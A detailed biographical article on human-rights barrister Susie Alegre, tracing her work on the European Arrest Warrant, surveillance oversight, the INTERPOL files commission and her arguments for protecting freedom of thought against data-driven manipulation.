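# Susie Alegre: her career as a human-rights lawyer and her work on technology and freedom of thought

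## From criminal practice to human-rights policy

Susie Alegre is a barrister from the Isle of Man who writes about how digital technology affects human rights, above all freedom of thought, which is the right to an inner mental life free from forced disclosure, manipulation and punishment. She is best known for two books, *Freedom to Think* (2022) and *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (May 2024), which is about artificial intelligence. The Financial Times and the Daily Telegraph both listed *Freedom to Think* among their technology books of the year, according to her Garden Court Chambers profile, *Dr Susie Alegre*. *Susie Alegre*, a short notice in the barristers' magazine Counsel, describes her as a legal pioneer in digital rights. She took up the subject in 2017, after reading how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters. By then she had been a lawyer for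 twenty years, mostly working on extradition, counter-terrorism and public accountability.

In England and Wales, a barrister is a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court and giving legal opinions. Most barristers are self-employed and share premises and staff in a group called chambers, rather than working for a firm. Chambers may also take on associate tenants, or associates, whose main work is usually elsewhere. Alegre has been an associate, so the name of her chambers at a given date is a poor guide to her work at the time.

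The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty applied by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its Article 9 protects freedom of thought and its Article 10 freedom of opinion and expression, but Article 3, against torture and inhuman treatment, and Article 6, on fair trial, mattered most in Alegre's early work. The right not to be tortured is absolute, meaning that no public interest can justify infringing it. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not become domestic law until Parliament makes it so. For decades, a person could complain of a breach in Strasbourg but could not sue on the Convention at home. The Human Rights Act 1998, which took full effect in October 2000, let people rely on Convention rights in United Kingdom courts.

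### Training and the criminal Bar

Alegre took her first degree, in French and philosophy, at Edinburgh in 1993. She spent the next two years in Spain, where she taught English and then worked as an interpreter and researcher at Gernika Gogoratuz, a conflict-resolution research centre in the Basque Country. There she assisted on a comparative study of the early release of politically motivated prisoners. The study, run by a Northern Irish association for the resettlement of offenders, went to Parliament as a contribution to the peace process. In an interview, JUSTICE's *Susie Alegre* (2015), she says she went into law to put theories of human rights and conflict resolution into practice.

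Alegre completed the conversion course for graduates in other subjects at the University of North London in 1996 and the Bar Vocational Course in 1997, when she was called to the Bar (formally admitted to the profession). New barristers must then complete pupillage, a year of supervised training split into two halves called sixes. Alegre applied but did not get a place. She instead became a trainee at the European Commission and persuaded the profession to count that as her second six. She then spent three months at the legal directorate of the Council of Europe, the body (separate from the European Union) to which the Strasbourg court belongs, before doing her first six in London. Both European traineeships dealt with extradition and international cooperation in criminal law. People had told her at the time that a barrister who spoke French and Spanish should do EU competition law, since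 criminal lawyers had no use for languages.

Her extradition experience got her into 3 Raymond Buildings, a London chambers with a specialist practice in international crime. She trained there for another six months and then "squatted", Bar slang for continuing to work from chambers without a permanent place. She left after eighteen months.

She has explained the departure in two ways, which may both be true. In 2024 she told Emma Park, editor of the *Freethinker*, that the state of the law was the reason. Crime had attracted her as the sharp end of the profession, but in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious offences, "you could not cite human rights to your average judge", whereas in policy a lawyer could work with human-rights law and change things. In the interview with JUSTICE, she said she took a break, did some freelance translation, travelled, set up a small organisation to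 help rural and indigenous people in Mexico, and came back to London to a policy job. Her legal point is sound, because before October 2000 a criminal court could consult the Convention to resolve an ambiguity in a statute, but a defendant could not assert Convention rights there.

No source gives dates for her time at 3 Raymond Buildings. Counting forward from 1997 through the traineeships, and back from her next post in late 2001, puts it between late 1998 and early 2001.

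### JUSTICE and the European Arrest Warrant

That next post was at JUSTICE, an all-party law-reform organisation and the British section of the International Commission of Jurists. Alegre started just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She was assigned to work on the human-rights effects of the European Union's new criminal-justice measures, the largest of which was the European Arrest Warrant.

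Until then, extradition between European states had been partly diplomatic. One ministry sent a request to another, and politicians had a say in the outcome. The conduct generally had to be a crime in both countries, a requirement called double criminality, and many states would not hand over their own citizens. EU leaders had agreed in 1999 that this system should be abolished. The attacks made the change urgent, and ministers formally adopted the warrant in June 2002, to apply from January 2004. Apap and Carrera (2004) explained how it worked in *European Arrest Warrant*, a brief for a Brussels policy institute.

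If a judge in Madrid wants a man in London for fraud, the judge issues a warrant requesting both his arrest and his surrender. It goes to the British judicial authorities, and no minister is involved in the decision. Fraud is on a list of 32 kinds of offence. If Spanish law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years for it, the London court does not check whether the same conduct is a crime in England. The court has ten days to decide if the man consents, and sixty if he fights the warrant, or ninety in exceptional cases. Britain should hand him over within ten days of the final decision. The court must refuse in only three situations: an amnesty covers the offence, a court has already finally judged him for the same acts, or he is too young to be criminally responsible. It may also refuse on certain optional grounds, but neither list includes a risk to the man's fundamental rights.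 The drafters dealt with rights in a general clause that preserved existing obligations but did not specify what a judge should do about them.

The underlying principle is mutual recognition, which means that a judicial decision made in one member state is valid in the others. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The European arrest warrant* explains that police and prosecutors needed to cooperate faster because borders had opened to criminals as well as tourists, but the states' criminal-justice systems differed radically and nobody proposed to merge them. Mutual recognition let each state keep its own system on the assumption that all of them were good enough.

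Alegre challenged that assumption in her work at JUSTICE. She and Marisa Leaf, who later succeeded her in the post, wrote a 168-page report for the organisation, *European Arrest Warrant: A Solution ahead of its time?* (2003). In *Mutual Recognition in European Judicial Cooperation*, published in the *European Law Journal* the next spring, Alegre and Leaf (2004) argued that the warrant presumes that criminal-justice systems across the EU are equivalent, and in particular that they all protect the rights of the defence adequately and to a comparable degree. They noted that problems with individual rights and legal certainty were already appearing before any state had put the warrant into practice, and described the EU's handling of them as a "litmus test" of its respect for fundamental rights in this field.

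They wanted a working European area of justice and proposed ways to reconcile it with full protection of rights, but they objected that the governments had built the fast procedure first and left the common safeguards for later. Apap and Carrera, who thought the warrant was a positive step, took a similar view. They quoted a concern in the 2003 report that the system might be "trying to run before it can walk", and argued that a standard set of safeguards should have been in place when the warrant came into force. They also had evidence that trust between member states was weak. Only eight of the fifteen member states were applying the warrant on 1 January 2004, and France, Italy and Austria had exempted older offences from it.

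Alegre put the same questions to the people who would have to run the system. At a London conference in July 2003, she chaired the session at which Baltasar Garzón, the Spanish magistrate who had sought General Pinochet's extradition, spoke on whether the warrant would take politics out of extradition or politicise the judges. She also gave the closing remarks, on European defence rights. The conference programme, JUSTICE's *European extradition in the 21st century* (2003), lists her as Senior Legal Officer.

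The British government responded to these concerns in December 2002, when a Home Office minister, Bob Ainsworth, told the Commons that anyone facing a warrant would get a hearing before a British judge, with a right of appeal, where there were concerns about Convention rights (Hansard, 2002). The Extradition Act 2003, on which Alegre worked at JUSTICE, required judges to consider those rights before ordering surrender. Mondaq's *The origins of the Human Rights Act as a safeguard against extradition* treats the provision as political reassurance, since the Human Rights Act already bound the courts to respect the Convention. The provision still gave suspects in Britain a safeguard that the EU's text had left vague, but it did not help suspects in countries whose judges accepted the presumption of equivalence without question. The argument was hard to settle because the more thoroughly each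 court checks, the closer the system comes to the slow extradition it replaced.

The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this question only in 2016, in the joined cases of Aranyosi and Căldăraru. A German court had asked whether it had to surrender two men to Hungary and Romania, whose prisons the European Court of Human Rights had already condemned. The Court of Justice set a two-stage test. The judge first looks for reliable, up-to-date evidence of general failings in the other state's prisons. If there is such evidence, the judge postpones surrender and seeks information from the state that issued the warrant to assess whether the person runs a real risk of inhuman treatment. If the risk cannot be excluded within a reasonable time, the judge may end the surrender procedure. In 2018 the Court extended this approach to the right to a fair trial, in a case about the independence of Polish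 judges.

The Court therefore accepted that equivalence is a presumption that can fail, which was Alegre and Leaf's starting point. But it kept the presumption and left suspects to rebut it case by case. Van Ballegooij and Bárd (2016), in *Mutual Recognition and Individual Rights*, thought this too uncertain and called for clearer EU legislation and permanent monitoring. Writing on the later ruling, Bárd warned that the practical hurdles facing the defence might outweigh the gain in principle. The EU did legislate piecemeal from 2010, adopting directives on interpretation, information for suspects and access to a lawyer several years after the warrant they should have accompanied.

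### Brussels, Warsaw and Uganda

Alegre left JUSTICE for Amnesty International's EU office in Brussels between July 2003 and March 2004. She had moved by the time of a workshop in Copenhagen on 15 and 16 March 2004, where she gave a paper as Amnesty's Executive Officer for Human Rights in the EU. Its title, *Respect for human rights as a key to effective judicial cooperation* (2004), turns the argument of the journal article into advice for governments. Her brief had widened to include discrimination and the plans for an EU agency on fundamental rights, but her main output was again about criminal law.

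Alegre co-wrote a 40-page analysis of EU counter-terrorism measures. Its executive summary, Amnesty International's *Human Rights dissolving at the borders* (2005), describes two cases in which extradition between EU states had failed shortly before the European arrest warrant came into force. Both depended on evidence allegedly obtained from a third person through torture or other ill-treatment. Amnesty concluded that a failure to respect human rights can itself obstruct extradition, and expected the warrant to run into similar trouble unless states could trust one another's procedural guarantees. The analysis also covered the EU's terrorist blacklists, which put people under serious restrictions with no judge supervising who was listed, and "rendition", the secret transfer of suspects across borders without legal process. Media and other reports had named Frankfurt, Mallorca and Shannon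 as stopping points for CIA flights, and Amnesty asked the EU to forbid the use of its airports and airspace for such transfers.

At the launch, Dick Oosting, who ran Amnesty's Brussels office, said that the analysis showed "a certain amount of abuse" but not mass infringement, as reported in Agence Europe's *Gijs de Vries and Jonathan Faull answer Amnesty International's criticism* (2005). Alegre debated the findings with De Vries, the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, and Faull, the senior Commission official for justice and security.

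By then she had changed jobs again. Amnesty International's press notice for the launch on 31 May 2005, *Lack of human rights safeguards undermines EU counter-terrorism effort* (2005), lists her as counter-terrorism adviser at the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) in Warsaw. ODIHR is the human-rights arm of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body whose members range from North America to Central Asia. After lobbying governments at JUSTICE and Amnesty, she now trained civil servants, police and members of the security services in countries including Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan.

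ODIHR's article *Upholding human rights in the fight against terrorism* describes how participants in the training received the facts of a real case from the Strasbourg court or another senior tribunal, argued over what the law required, and only then learned how the judges had ruled. The first national session took place in Kyrgyzstan in November, probably in 2005. The trainers taught that the ban on torture is absolute, even in deportation and extradition cases. Alegre accepted that states have real security reasons for restricting a detainee's access to a lawyer, but pointed out that a lawyer's presence also helps to prevent torture. She also argued that being too quick to ban opposition and civil-society groups closes off legitimate protest and can push people towards extremism.

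It is hard to say how much else Alegre produced in Warsaw. The OSCE lists several ODIHR papers on counter-terrorism from 2006 and 2007, including one on extradition, without naming authors. Cooper (2007) is credited as the writer of the office's best-known text of the period, *Countering Terrorism, Protecting Human Rights*, a manual for officials. Alegre told JUSTICE that she stayed a couple of years and left when her contract ended, which suggests she left around 2007. By April 2009 Kelly Low was ODIHR's adviser on anti-terrorism issues, though the office may have had more than one. Asia-Plus' *OSCE meeting focuses on better understanding of extremism to combat terrorism* (2009) quotes Low from a meeting in Tajikistan.

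After Warsaw she went freelance. She trained people in the justice systems of countries such as Rwanda and Turkey, and wrote policy papers for the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the United Nations and non-governmental organisations.

Her work for the European Union in Uganda is the least documented part of these years. Garden Court Chambers lists it under "Governance and Accountability", and Park says it concerned anti-corruption measures. Neither gives its dates or the title of any resulting report. It probably came after her JUSTICE interview, in which she describes her freelance work as current but does not mention the Uganda work. The year is still uncertain because the interview is dated January 2015 but seems to have been given some years earlier.

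## Oversight and judicial posts, 2014 to 2026

At JUSTICE, Amnesty and ODIHR, Alegre had argued about how officials should use their powers. From the 2010s she also held posts in which she checked how officials used those powers, or decided disputes. Some were part-time and overlapped. At the start of 2022, for example, she was both the Isle of Man's surveillance commissioner and a deputy judge of the High Court in London.

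### The Financial Ombudsman Service

According to her Garden Court Chambers profile, Alegre spent several years as an ombudsman at the Financial Ombudsman Service, working on complex, high-impact cases. The profile does not give dates for the post. Parliament created the Service, which appoints its own ombudsmen, under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to settle disputes between consumers and financial firms out of court.

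A customer whose insurer refuses a claim must first complain to the insurer. If that fails, a case handler at the Service investigates and proposes an outcome, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman takes the law into account but decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. A decision that the customer accepts binds the firm, up to a cap on compensation. The firm cannot appeal on the merits but can ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. A customer who rejects the decision can still sue.

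### The Isle of Man and St Helena

From 2014 to 2022 Alegre was Interception of Communications Commissioner for the Isle of Man, a Crown dependency outside the United Kingdom with its own parliament and surveillance laws. An interception warrant lets the authorities secretly listen to a person's calls or read their messages. The person usually never finds out and so cannot complain to a court, which is the main reason for having a commissioner.

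The United Kingdom set up an office of this kind in 1985, and the Isle of Man passed its own Interception of Communications Act in 1988. Under the British scheme, a minister signed each warrant and the commissioner inspected the paperwork only afterwards. The commissioner checked whether the minister had proper legal grounds, such as preventing serious crime, and whether officials were limiting the copying of intercepted material and destroying what they no longer needed. The commissioner could criticise a warrant but not cancel it. The commissioner's annual report went to the head of government and, with any sensitive passages removed, to the legislature. The Garden Court profile gives the dates of Alegre's commissionership but not who appointed her or what her reports found. She had held the post for about three years when she began to study how companies use personal data to influence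 people.

Her other island work was advisory. She founded and directs the Island Rights Initiative, which promotes human rights in small island jurisdictions. Garden Court Chambers describes it in one place as a non-profit organisation and in another as a consultancy. She has advised the governments of the Isle of Man and of St Helena, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on legislative reform and constitutional issues. She also represented St Helena's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which monitors the government's record on rights, in an appeal to the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for both islands. The profile does not name the case or give its outcome.

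### Deputy High Court judge

In 2021 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, appointed Alegre and 39 others as deputy High Court judges, who work part-time and try cases that would otherwise go to a full High Court judge. The Judicial Appointments Commission had run an open competition for the posts. The Judiciary of England and Wales' official list, *Section 9(4) Deputy High Court Judges*, names her as Susan Alegre and gives the term as a single fixed period of six years. She was one of 11 appointees who were not Queen's Counsel, the senior rank of the Bar.

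Doughty Street Chambers, her chambers at the time, announced in *Susie Alegre appointed as a Deputy High Court Judge* that she would start on 1 October 2021 and sit for a minimum of around 30 days a year. The appointment covered all three divisions of the High Court, but she was due to sit in the Queen's Bench Division (now the King's Bench Division), which hears contract, injury and defamation claims, judicial reviews and extradition appeals.

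A six-year term from that date runs to the end of September 2027. Whether she still holds the post is uncertain, because her Garden Court profile mentions her other public posts but not this one.

### The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files

Alegre's seat on the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) brought her back to extradition. INTERPOL has 196 member countries and cannot arrest anyone. When a country wants a fugitive, its National Central Bureau, the police office that deals with INTERPOL, asks the General Secretariat in Lyon to circulate a red notice, a request for police elsewhere to locate and provisionally arrest the person. INTERPOL's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, but a government pursuing a dissident can describe the case as ordinary fraud.

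The CCF dates from 1982 and took its present form under a 2017 Statute. INTERPOL's member countries elect its seven members by vote in the General Assembly. The members sit in two chambers: the Supervisory and Advisory Chamber, which checks how INTERPOL handles personal data in general, and the Requests Chamber, which decides individual cases. Alegre has sat in the Requests Chamber since 11 March 2022 as its lawyer with data-protection expertise, according to INTERPOL's *About the CCF*. The other four seats there are for expertise in criminal law, police cooperation, human rights, and senior judicial or prosecutorial work. Her Garden Court profile describes her as the only UK lawyer ever appointed to the CCF.

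Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. They receive a lump sum, which the rules distinguish from a salary.

### How a person challenges a red notice

Suppose a businessman living abroad learns that his home country has obtained a red notice against him for fraud, and he believes the real motive is political. The operating rules of the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) set out much of the procedure for challenging the notice (INTERPOL, 2017). The CCF last amended these rules on 26 March 2026.

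Applicants use an online portal to ask to see the data INTERPOL holds on them, or to have it corrected or deleted. A deletion request must include a copy of an identity document, an argument of no more than ten pages in Arabic, English, French or Spanish, and a list of the supporting documents. Applicants represented by a lawyer must also send a signed power of attorney. The Requests Chamber closes any request that does not meet these conditions. Under the Statute, it should make this first check within a month.

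The Chamber then consults the National Central Bureau that asked for the notice, and it may also consult the General Secretariat. It can ask the businessman for more information, but it holds a hearing only if it thinks one necessary. It decides whether INTERPOL's processing of the data complies with INTERPOL's own rules, so it does not rule on whether he committed the fraud.

The CCF holds four private sessions a year, where its members usually decide cases. At least three of the five members must be present. They decide by majority and may not abstain. Members must withdraw from any case in which they have previously acted or the data came from their own country, so Alegre cannot hear a challenge to a British notice. Because deliberations are secret, outsiders cannot tell how she has voted or whether her data-protection background has changed any result.

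The Statute allows the Chamber nine months from admitting a request to decide on deletion and four months to decide on access, with extensions in exceptional cases. The Chamber must give reasons for its decision, which is final and binds the General Secretariat to delete the data if ordered to. If the businessman loses, he can apply for revision only if he discovers a fact that could have changed the outcome, and he must apply within six months of discovering it.

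Deletion removes the data from INTERPOL's system but does not cancel the warrant in the person's home country, and it may come too late if another country has already arrested them. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) describes the case of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur whom Moroccan police detained at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese red notice. INTERPOL withdrew the notice the next month, but Hasan spent 43 months in jail. The withdrawal came before Alegre joined the CCF, and Tatlow does not attribute it to a CCF decision.

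### Delay and disclosure

The main criticism of the CCF comes from the defence lawyers who use it. In *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), the European Criminal Bar Association supports the institution and welcomes the past decade's reforms, but objects to how long the CCF takes and how little applicants learn while they wait.

The CCF very frequently misses its deadlines, and applicants rarely hear why. While they wait, they may not know whether they can safely travel or do business. The lawyers also point out that a country can keep a bad notice in place by answering the CCF slowly, since there is no clear published rule for what happens if the country does not reply.

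In its activity report for 2023, which the European Criminal Bar Association quotes, the CCF attributed the delays to its limited resources, the growing number of requests and the need to get information from the parties. Individual requests did rise, from 807 in 2016 to 1,594 in 2022, the year Alegre joined, and to an estimated 2,399 in 2024. Tatlow reports that Sandra Grossman, a Washington lawyer who takes these cases, also blames slowness at INTERPOL on a lack of money or priority for the people who check notices. If that is right, reducing the delays depends more on the member countries that fund INTERPOL than on the CCF's members.

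The objection about disclosure is harder for the CCF to answer. In the businessman's case, the Chamber would question his home country, which could usually infer his allegations from the questions. The Chamber would not normally show him the country's replies before deciding. He would first read a summary of them in the decision, when his only recourse was the narrow revision procedure. The lawyers argue that this breaches equality of arms, the principle that each side must be able to respond to the other's case. They contrast it with the UN Human Rights Committee's practice of sending each side's submissions to the other before it reaches a view.

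The CCF has a reasonable position on the withheld material that is sensitive. It treats secrecy as an exception that it must interpret strictly, and it has said that it may delete data when a country neither answers its questions properly nor allows disclosure. But the lawyers also complain that the CCF withholds material that the country is willing to show the applicant and that will appear in the decision anyway. Confidentiality cannot justify withholding that material. The CCF lacks time for another round of submissions, although the lawyers reply that late disclosure already causes delay by leading to more applications for revision.

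INTERPOL generally enjoys immunity from suit in national courts, and its claim to that immunity is stronger if people have a reasonable alternative to suing. In 2016, a former CCF chair warned the General Assembly that INTERPOL might have its immunity challenged if there was no effective remedy.

On 23 September 2025, Alegre spoke on the CCF's behalf to a committee of the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. Her slides, INTERPOL's *The role and functions of the Commission* (2025), describe the CCF as an independent "quasi-judicial body" that provides "an effective remedy", on the grounds that its decisions are final, binding and reasoned. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association's account of the talk, *Inside INTERPOL* (2025), repeats the description without recording any challenge to it. The slides show the rise in requests but do not deal with missed deadlines or late disclosure. Binding decisions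 make the CCF much more than an advisory panel, but whether the remedy is effective also depends on when the decision arrives and whether the applicant could answer the case against him. The defence lawyers have the stronger argument on both points.

Reform has continued since the talk. The General Assembly amended the Statute in November 2025. The defence lawyers published their report in February 2026 and asked the CCF to write a proper exchange of submissions into its operating rules, but the rules it adopted six weeks later do not include one. In 2026, INTERPOL again invited outside views on the Statute in its *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026).

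### The 2026 election

The mandates of Alegre and the other six members end on 11 March 2027. Members can serve a second term of three years, and five of the seven stood again. Alegre and Yves Poullet, the Belgian data-protection expert, are not on the list of eligible candidates that INTERPOL (2026) published before the election. Candidates need a nomination from a member country, so Alegre may not have wanted another term, or the United Kingdom may have chosen not to nominate her. The British nominees were Ben Hayes, who stood for her seat and two other seats, and Amanda Weston, who stood for the human-rights seat. Mohamed Kamara of Lebanon, the CCF's vice-chairperson, and Vitalii Kasap of Ukraine also stood for Alegre's seat.

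The General Assembly met in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026. Red Notice Monitor (2026) is a website edited by two lawyers who represent people challenging notices. Before the meeting, it called Hong Kong an uncomfortable place to choose a body that guards against political misuse, given the evidence that governments use notices against dissidents. It also argued that the human-rights seats matter most in political cases, although every member of the Requests Chamber has one vote.

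The vote took place on 1 December, and at least one sitting member lost. Padmini Singh, director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, won 83 of the 131 votes to the Moroccan candidate's 34, according to IANS's *CBI's Prosecution Director elected to Commission for Control of INTERPOL's Files* (2026). Hamza Es-Said, who sits with Alegre in the Requests Chamber, was the only Moroccan standing. It is not yet clear who won Alegre's seat.

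The same assembly gave the new members more to supervise by making permanent the silver notice, which countries had been testing as a way to trace assets across borders. Ben Keith, an editor of Red Notice Monitor, told Tatlow that silver notices are useful against crime but go through fewer checks than red notices, and that a person could go bankrupt while waiting months or years for one to be removed.

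## The turn to freedom of thought, 2017 to 2024

Alegre read about Cambridge Analytica early in 2017, a year before the company became front-page news. She had worked on privacy and data protection for years, but in a 2023 Carnegie Council podcast she called reading about the company "the real light bulb moment".

Cambridge Analytica called its method "behavioural microtargeting". As Alegre understood it, the company inferred people's personalities from their data, looked for psychological weak points, and used Facebook to send each person the message most likely to influence them. She did not expect this to turn a Remain voter into a Leave voter, but thought it might affect whether someone voted at all, which could be enough to decide a close election. Before the 2016 referendum, everyone in her Facebook feed had agreed with her, and she had not campaigned. In Response-ability.tech's *An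 interview with Susie Alegre* (2022), she said she would never know whether somebody had deliberately made her complacent.

Alegre thought that data-protection law, which governs who may hold personal data and what they may do with it, missed the main harm. She came to describe privacy as a "gateway" right that matters because personal data gives other people access to the mind.

It is doubtful that the method worked. Mavinkurve and Lévesque (2024) write in *New Technologies Challenge Freedom of Thought* that the company obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and that the scandal showed how effectively social media can manipulate voters. The misuse of data is well established, but the effect on voters is not. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, reported in October 2020 that the company had mostly used familiar techniques and that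 some of its own staff doubted their accuracy. She also found that it had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. Her investigation was about data, so it did not test whether the advertising had changed anyone's vote.

In her first article on the subject, *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), Alegre acknowledged that others questioned whether the technique worked. But she argued that an attempt to change people's opinions without their knowledge was enough to raise the legal question.

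She also argues that a guess about someone's mind can harm them even when it is wrong. Her example, which she gave to Park among others, is a witch trial in a seventeenth-century Scottish village. The witchfinder sees a woman with a wart and a black cat, infers that she is a witch, and has her burned, whether or not she ever had "a witchy thought". Alegre compares this to a lender that judges a customer risky from data about how they live, with no direct evidence that they are.

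### The right and its three elements

Article 18 of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights repeats this right, and Article 10 adds the freedom to hold opinions. Governments can restrict the outer side of these rights, such as worship or speech, for reasons such as public safety. Lawyers call the inner side the forum internum. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, said in 1993 that the treaty allows no limits on freedom of thought, even in a public emergency.

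This makes it very different from the right to privacy. If the police search someone's phone, a court can accept that they interfered with the owner's privacy and still find the search lawful because it was a proportionate way to investigate a serious crime. Freedom of thought is absolute, so a court that finds an interference with it must rule against the state. The whole dispute is therefore about what counts as an interference, and Alegre wrote in 2017 that this threshold was becoming "less and less clear".

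Alegre defines freedom of thought using three elements that she credits to the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen, who set them out in a 2006 textbook. They are the right to keep one's thoughts private, the right not to have them manipulated, and the right not to be punished for them alone. She told Park that the first supports the other two, since someone who knows what you think, or believes they do, can manipulate or punish you more easily.

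The elements apply, for example, to emotion recognition at work, where software infers people's feelings from signs such as their facial expressions or voices. Mavinkurve and Lévesque describe a system at Canon Information Technology's Beijing office that requires employees to smile at a camera to enter the building. The company said the system promoted a positive atmosphere.

When the software tries to detect an employee's bad mood, it takes information she did not choose to give, which engages the first element. Alegre thinks such systems should be illegal for this reason alone. The second element is engaged because the employer wants to change how the employee feels, and because she may start to police her own thoughts. Alegre compares this effect to that of the telescreen in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which leads people to keep a bland, contented face. If a manager then marks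 the employee down as disaffected, that engages the third element, even if she was only tired.

The employer could answer that it is regulating behaviour, as a shop does when it tells staff to smile at customers. That defence is fair if the camera only checks for a smile, but much weaker if the employer treats the worker's face as evidence of her attitude and acts on it.

The European Union's AI Act now bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Rinaldi (2027), in *Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind*, points out that broad exemptions still allow it for the military, national security and law enforcement, and argues for an absolute ban based on Article 9. The Act gives Alegre much of what she wanted for workplaces and schools. But by exempting the security services, legislators are weighing one interest against another, which an absolute right is supposed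 to prevent.

### Old rights and new technology

Alegre disagreed with scholars who thought that new technology required new rights, such as the right to "mental self-determination" that Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had proposed. She argued that the existing right to freedom of thought was already absolute, and that a new one with limits would dilute it.

Her approach depends on courts being willing to apply the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights to technology its drafters could not have imagined. Her favourite precedent is *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972, a court on the Isle of Man sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch for assaulting an older pupil, and a policeman carried out the sentence. Corporal punishment had been common in Europe when governments drafted the Convention, but the European Court of Human Rights held that the birching was degrading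 punishment and violated Article 3. The Court called the Convention a "living instrument", to be read in the light of present-day conditions.

*Tyrer* shows that the meaning of an absolute right can change, but it is a less helpful precedent than Alegre suggests. By her own account, the judges were following the other members of the Council of Europe, almost all of which had already abolished corporal punishment. There is no similar agreement against targeted advertising, which is lawful and very common. In the 2017 article, she considered whether a living right might also shrink as people got used to giving up their data. She rejected this as a betrayal of the people who had fought for the right, but a court would probably want a legal argument as well as this moral one.

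### Degrees, a book and policy papers

The 2017 article, published in the *European Human Rights Law Review*, went well beyond elections. One of its examples was an experiment in which Facebook altered the mix of positive and negative posts that users saw and found that the users' own posts shifted the same way. Another was an insurer's plan, which Facebook blocked, to set young drivers' premiums by analysing their Facebook posts for signs of personality. Alegre also thought that the British government's "Nudge Unit", which uses behavioural science to encourage people to make better choices, would have to consider whether its methods interfered with freedom of thought.

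Alegre then studied for a master's in international and European human-rights law at Nantes from 2018 to 2019, according to her SpeakerHub profile. Garden Court Chambers also dates the degree to 2019. She received a doctorate in international human-rights law from the University of Roehampton in 2021. Kunstmatrix's *Susie Alegre (United Kingdom)* describes it as a PhD "by prior publication", in which a university examines work the candidate has already published instead of a new thesis. By 2020, she was also a research fellow at Roehampton and an adjunct assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin, according to *Digital Rights*, an Oxford Faculty of Law notice for a talk.

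The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian policy institute, published her brief *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age* in May 2021. It described her as a senior fellow by September 2022, and the fellowship probably began between those dates.

Two UN documents addressed freedom of thought in 2021. In March, the Committee on the Rights of the Child issued a general comment, its formal guidance on interpreting a treaty, on children's rights in the digital environment. The Committee encouraged states to prohibit practices that manipulate children's thoughts, for example by analysing their emotions. In October, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, presented the first report devoted to freedom of thought by anyone in that post. Alegre has cited both documents in support of her argument, but she has not claimed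 any part in them, and there is no evidence that she helped write either.

*Freedom to Think* came out in Britain in April 2022 and in North America that July. Alegre wanted to reach people who would never read a policy paper, so she began with history. She described the witch trials and the work of Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist with links to CIA research. Cameron used sleep deprivation and white noise on patients in Canada who had come to him with conditions such as depression, trying to wipe their minds and replace what had been there. A more recent example is an Indian murder trial in which the court convicted a woman based on brain imaging that supposedly showed she was lying. A later court overturned the conviction.

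Her main proposal is to ban certain uses of data outright, whatever the user has agreed to. She told Response-ability.tech that advertisers may show tents to someone looking at a camping website, but should not be allowed to work out that someone scrolling through Facebook at three in the morning is feeling low and then offer them online gambling. In her view, ticking a consent box does not make this acceptable, because nobody can consent to losing an absolute right. But she said in the same interview that many of the practices in the book would not necessarily violate the right "in the strict kind of legal sense". She had included them to show where technology was heading.

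Reviewing the book in the Financial Times, Mary Fitzgerald thought that treating data privacy as a matter of inner freedom might "capture the popular imagination" in a way that data-protection law had not. The book was longlisted for the Moore Prize for Human Rights Writing, according to the bookseller Abbey's page for her next book, *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*, and in 2023 it was shortlisted for the Royal Society of Literature's Christopher Bland Prize. The Carnegie Council calls it "award-winning", but neither of these listings was a win.

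In her September 2022 CIGI brief *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, Alegre suggested that the UN appoint a special envoy, issue a new general comment through the Human Rights Committee and possibly adopt a new treaty. The treaty would spell out states' duties, as the Convention against Torture does, without creating a new right. She also wanted lawmakers to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a plausible serious harm before anyone has proved it.

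She and Aaron Shull, CIGI's managing director, then led a programme of research papers called *Legitimate Influence or Unlawful Manipulation?* They finished with a joint report, CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), which examines four kinds of technology, from the least to the most invasive:

- Persuasive technology, such as social-media feeds that use personal data to hold people's attention.
- Eye tracking, which helps disabled people to control devices but also shows marketers what catches a shopper's interest.
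- Brain scanning combined with AI language models. Researchers at the University of Texas had used it to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, though not an exact transcript.
- Brain implants, such as the one that Elon Musk's company Neuralink first placed in a person in January 2024.

Alegre and Shull asked the Human Rights Committee for a general comment with a legal test for telling lawful influence from unlawful manipulation.

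### Where the argument is weakest

Courts have said little about any of this. When Alegre wrote her first article, the European Court of Human Rights had never decided an Article 9 case directly about thought, as opposed to religion, conscience or belief. Ligthart and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* that scholars still disagree about what the right covers.

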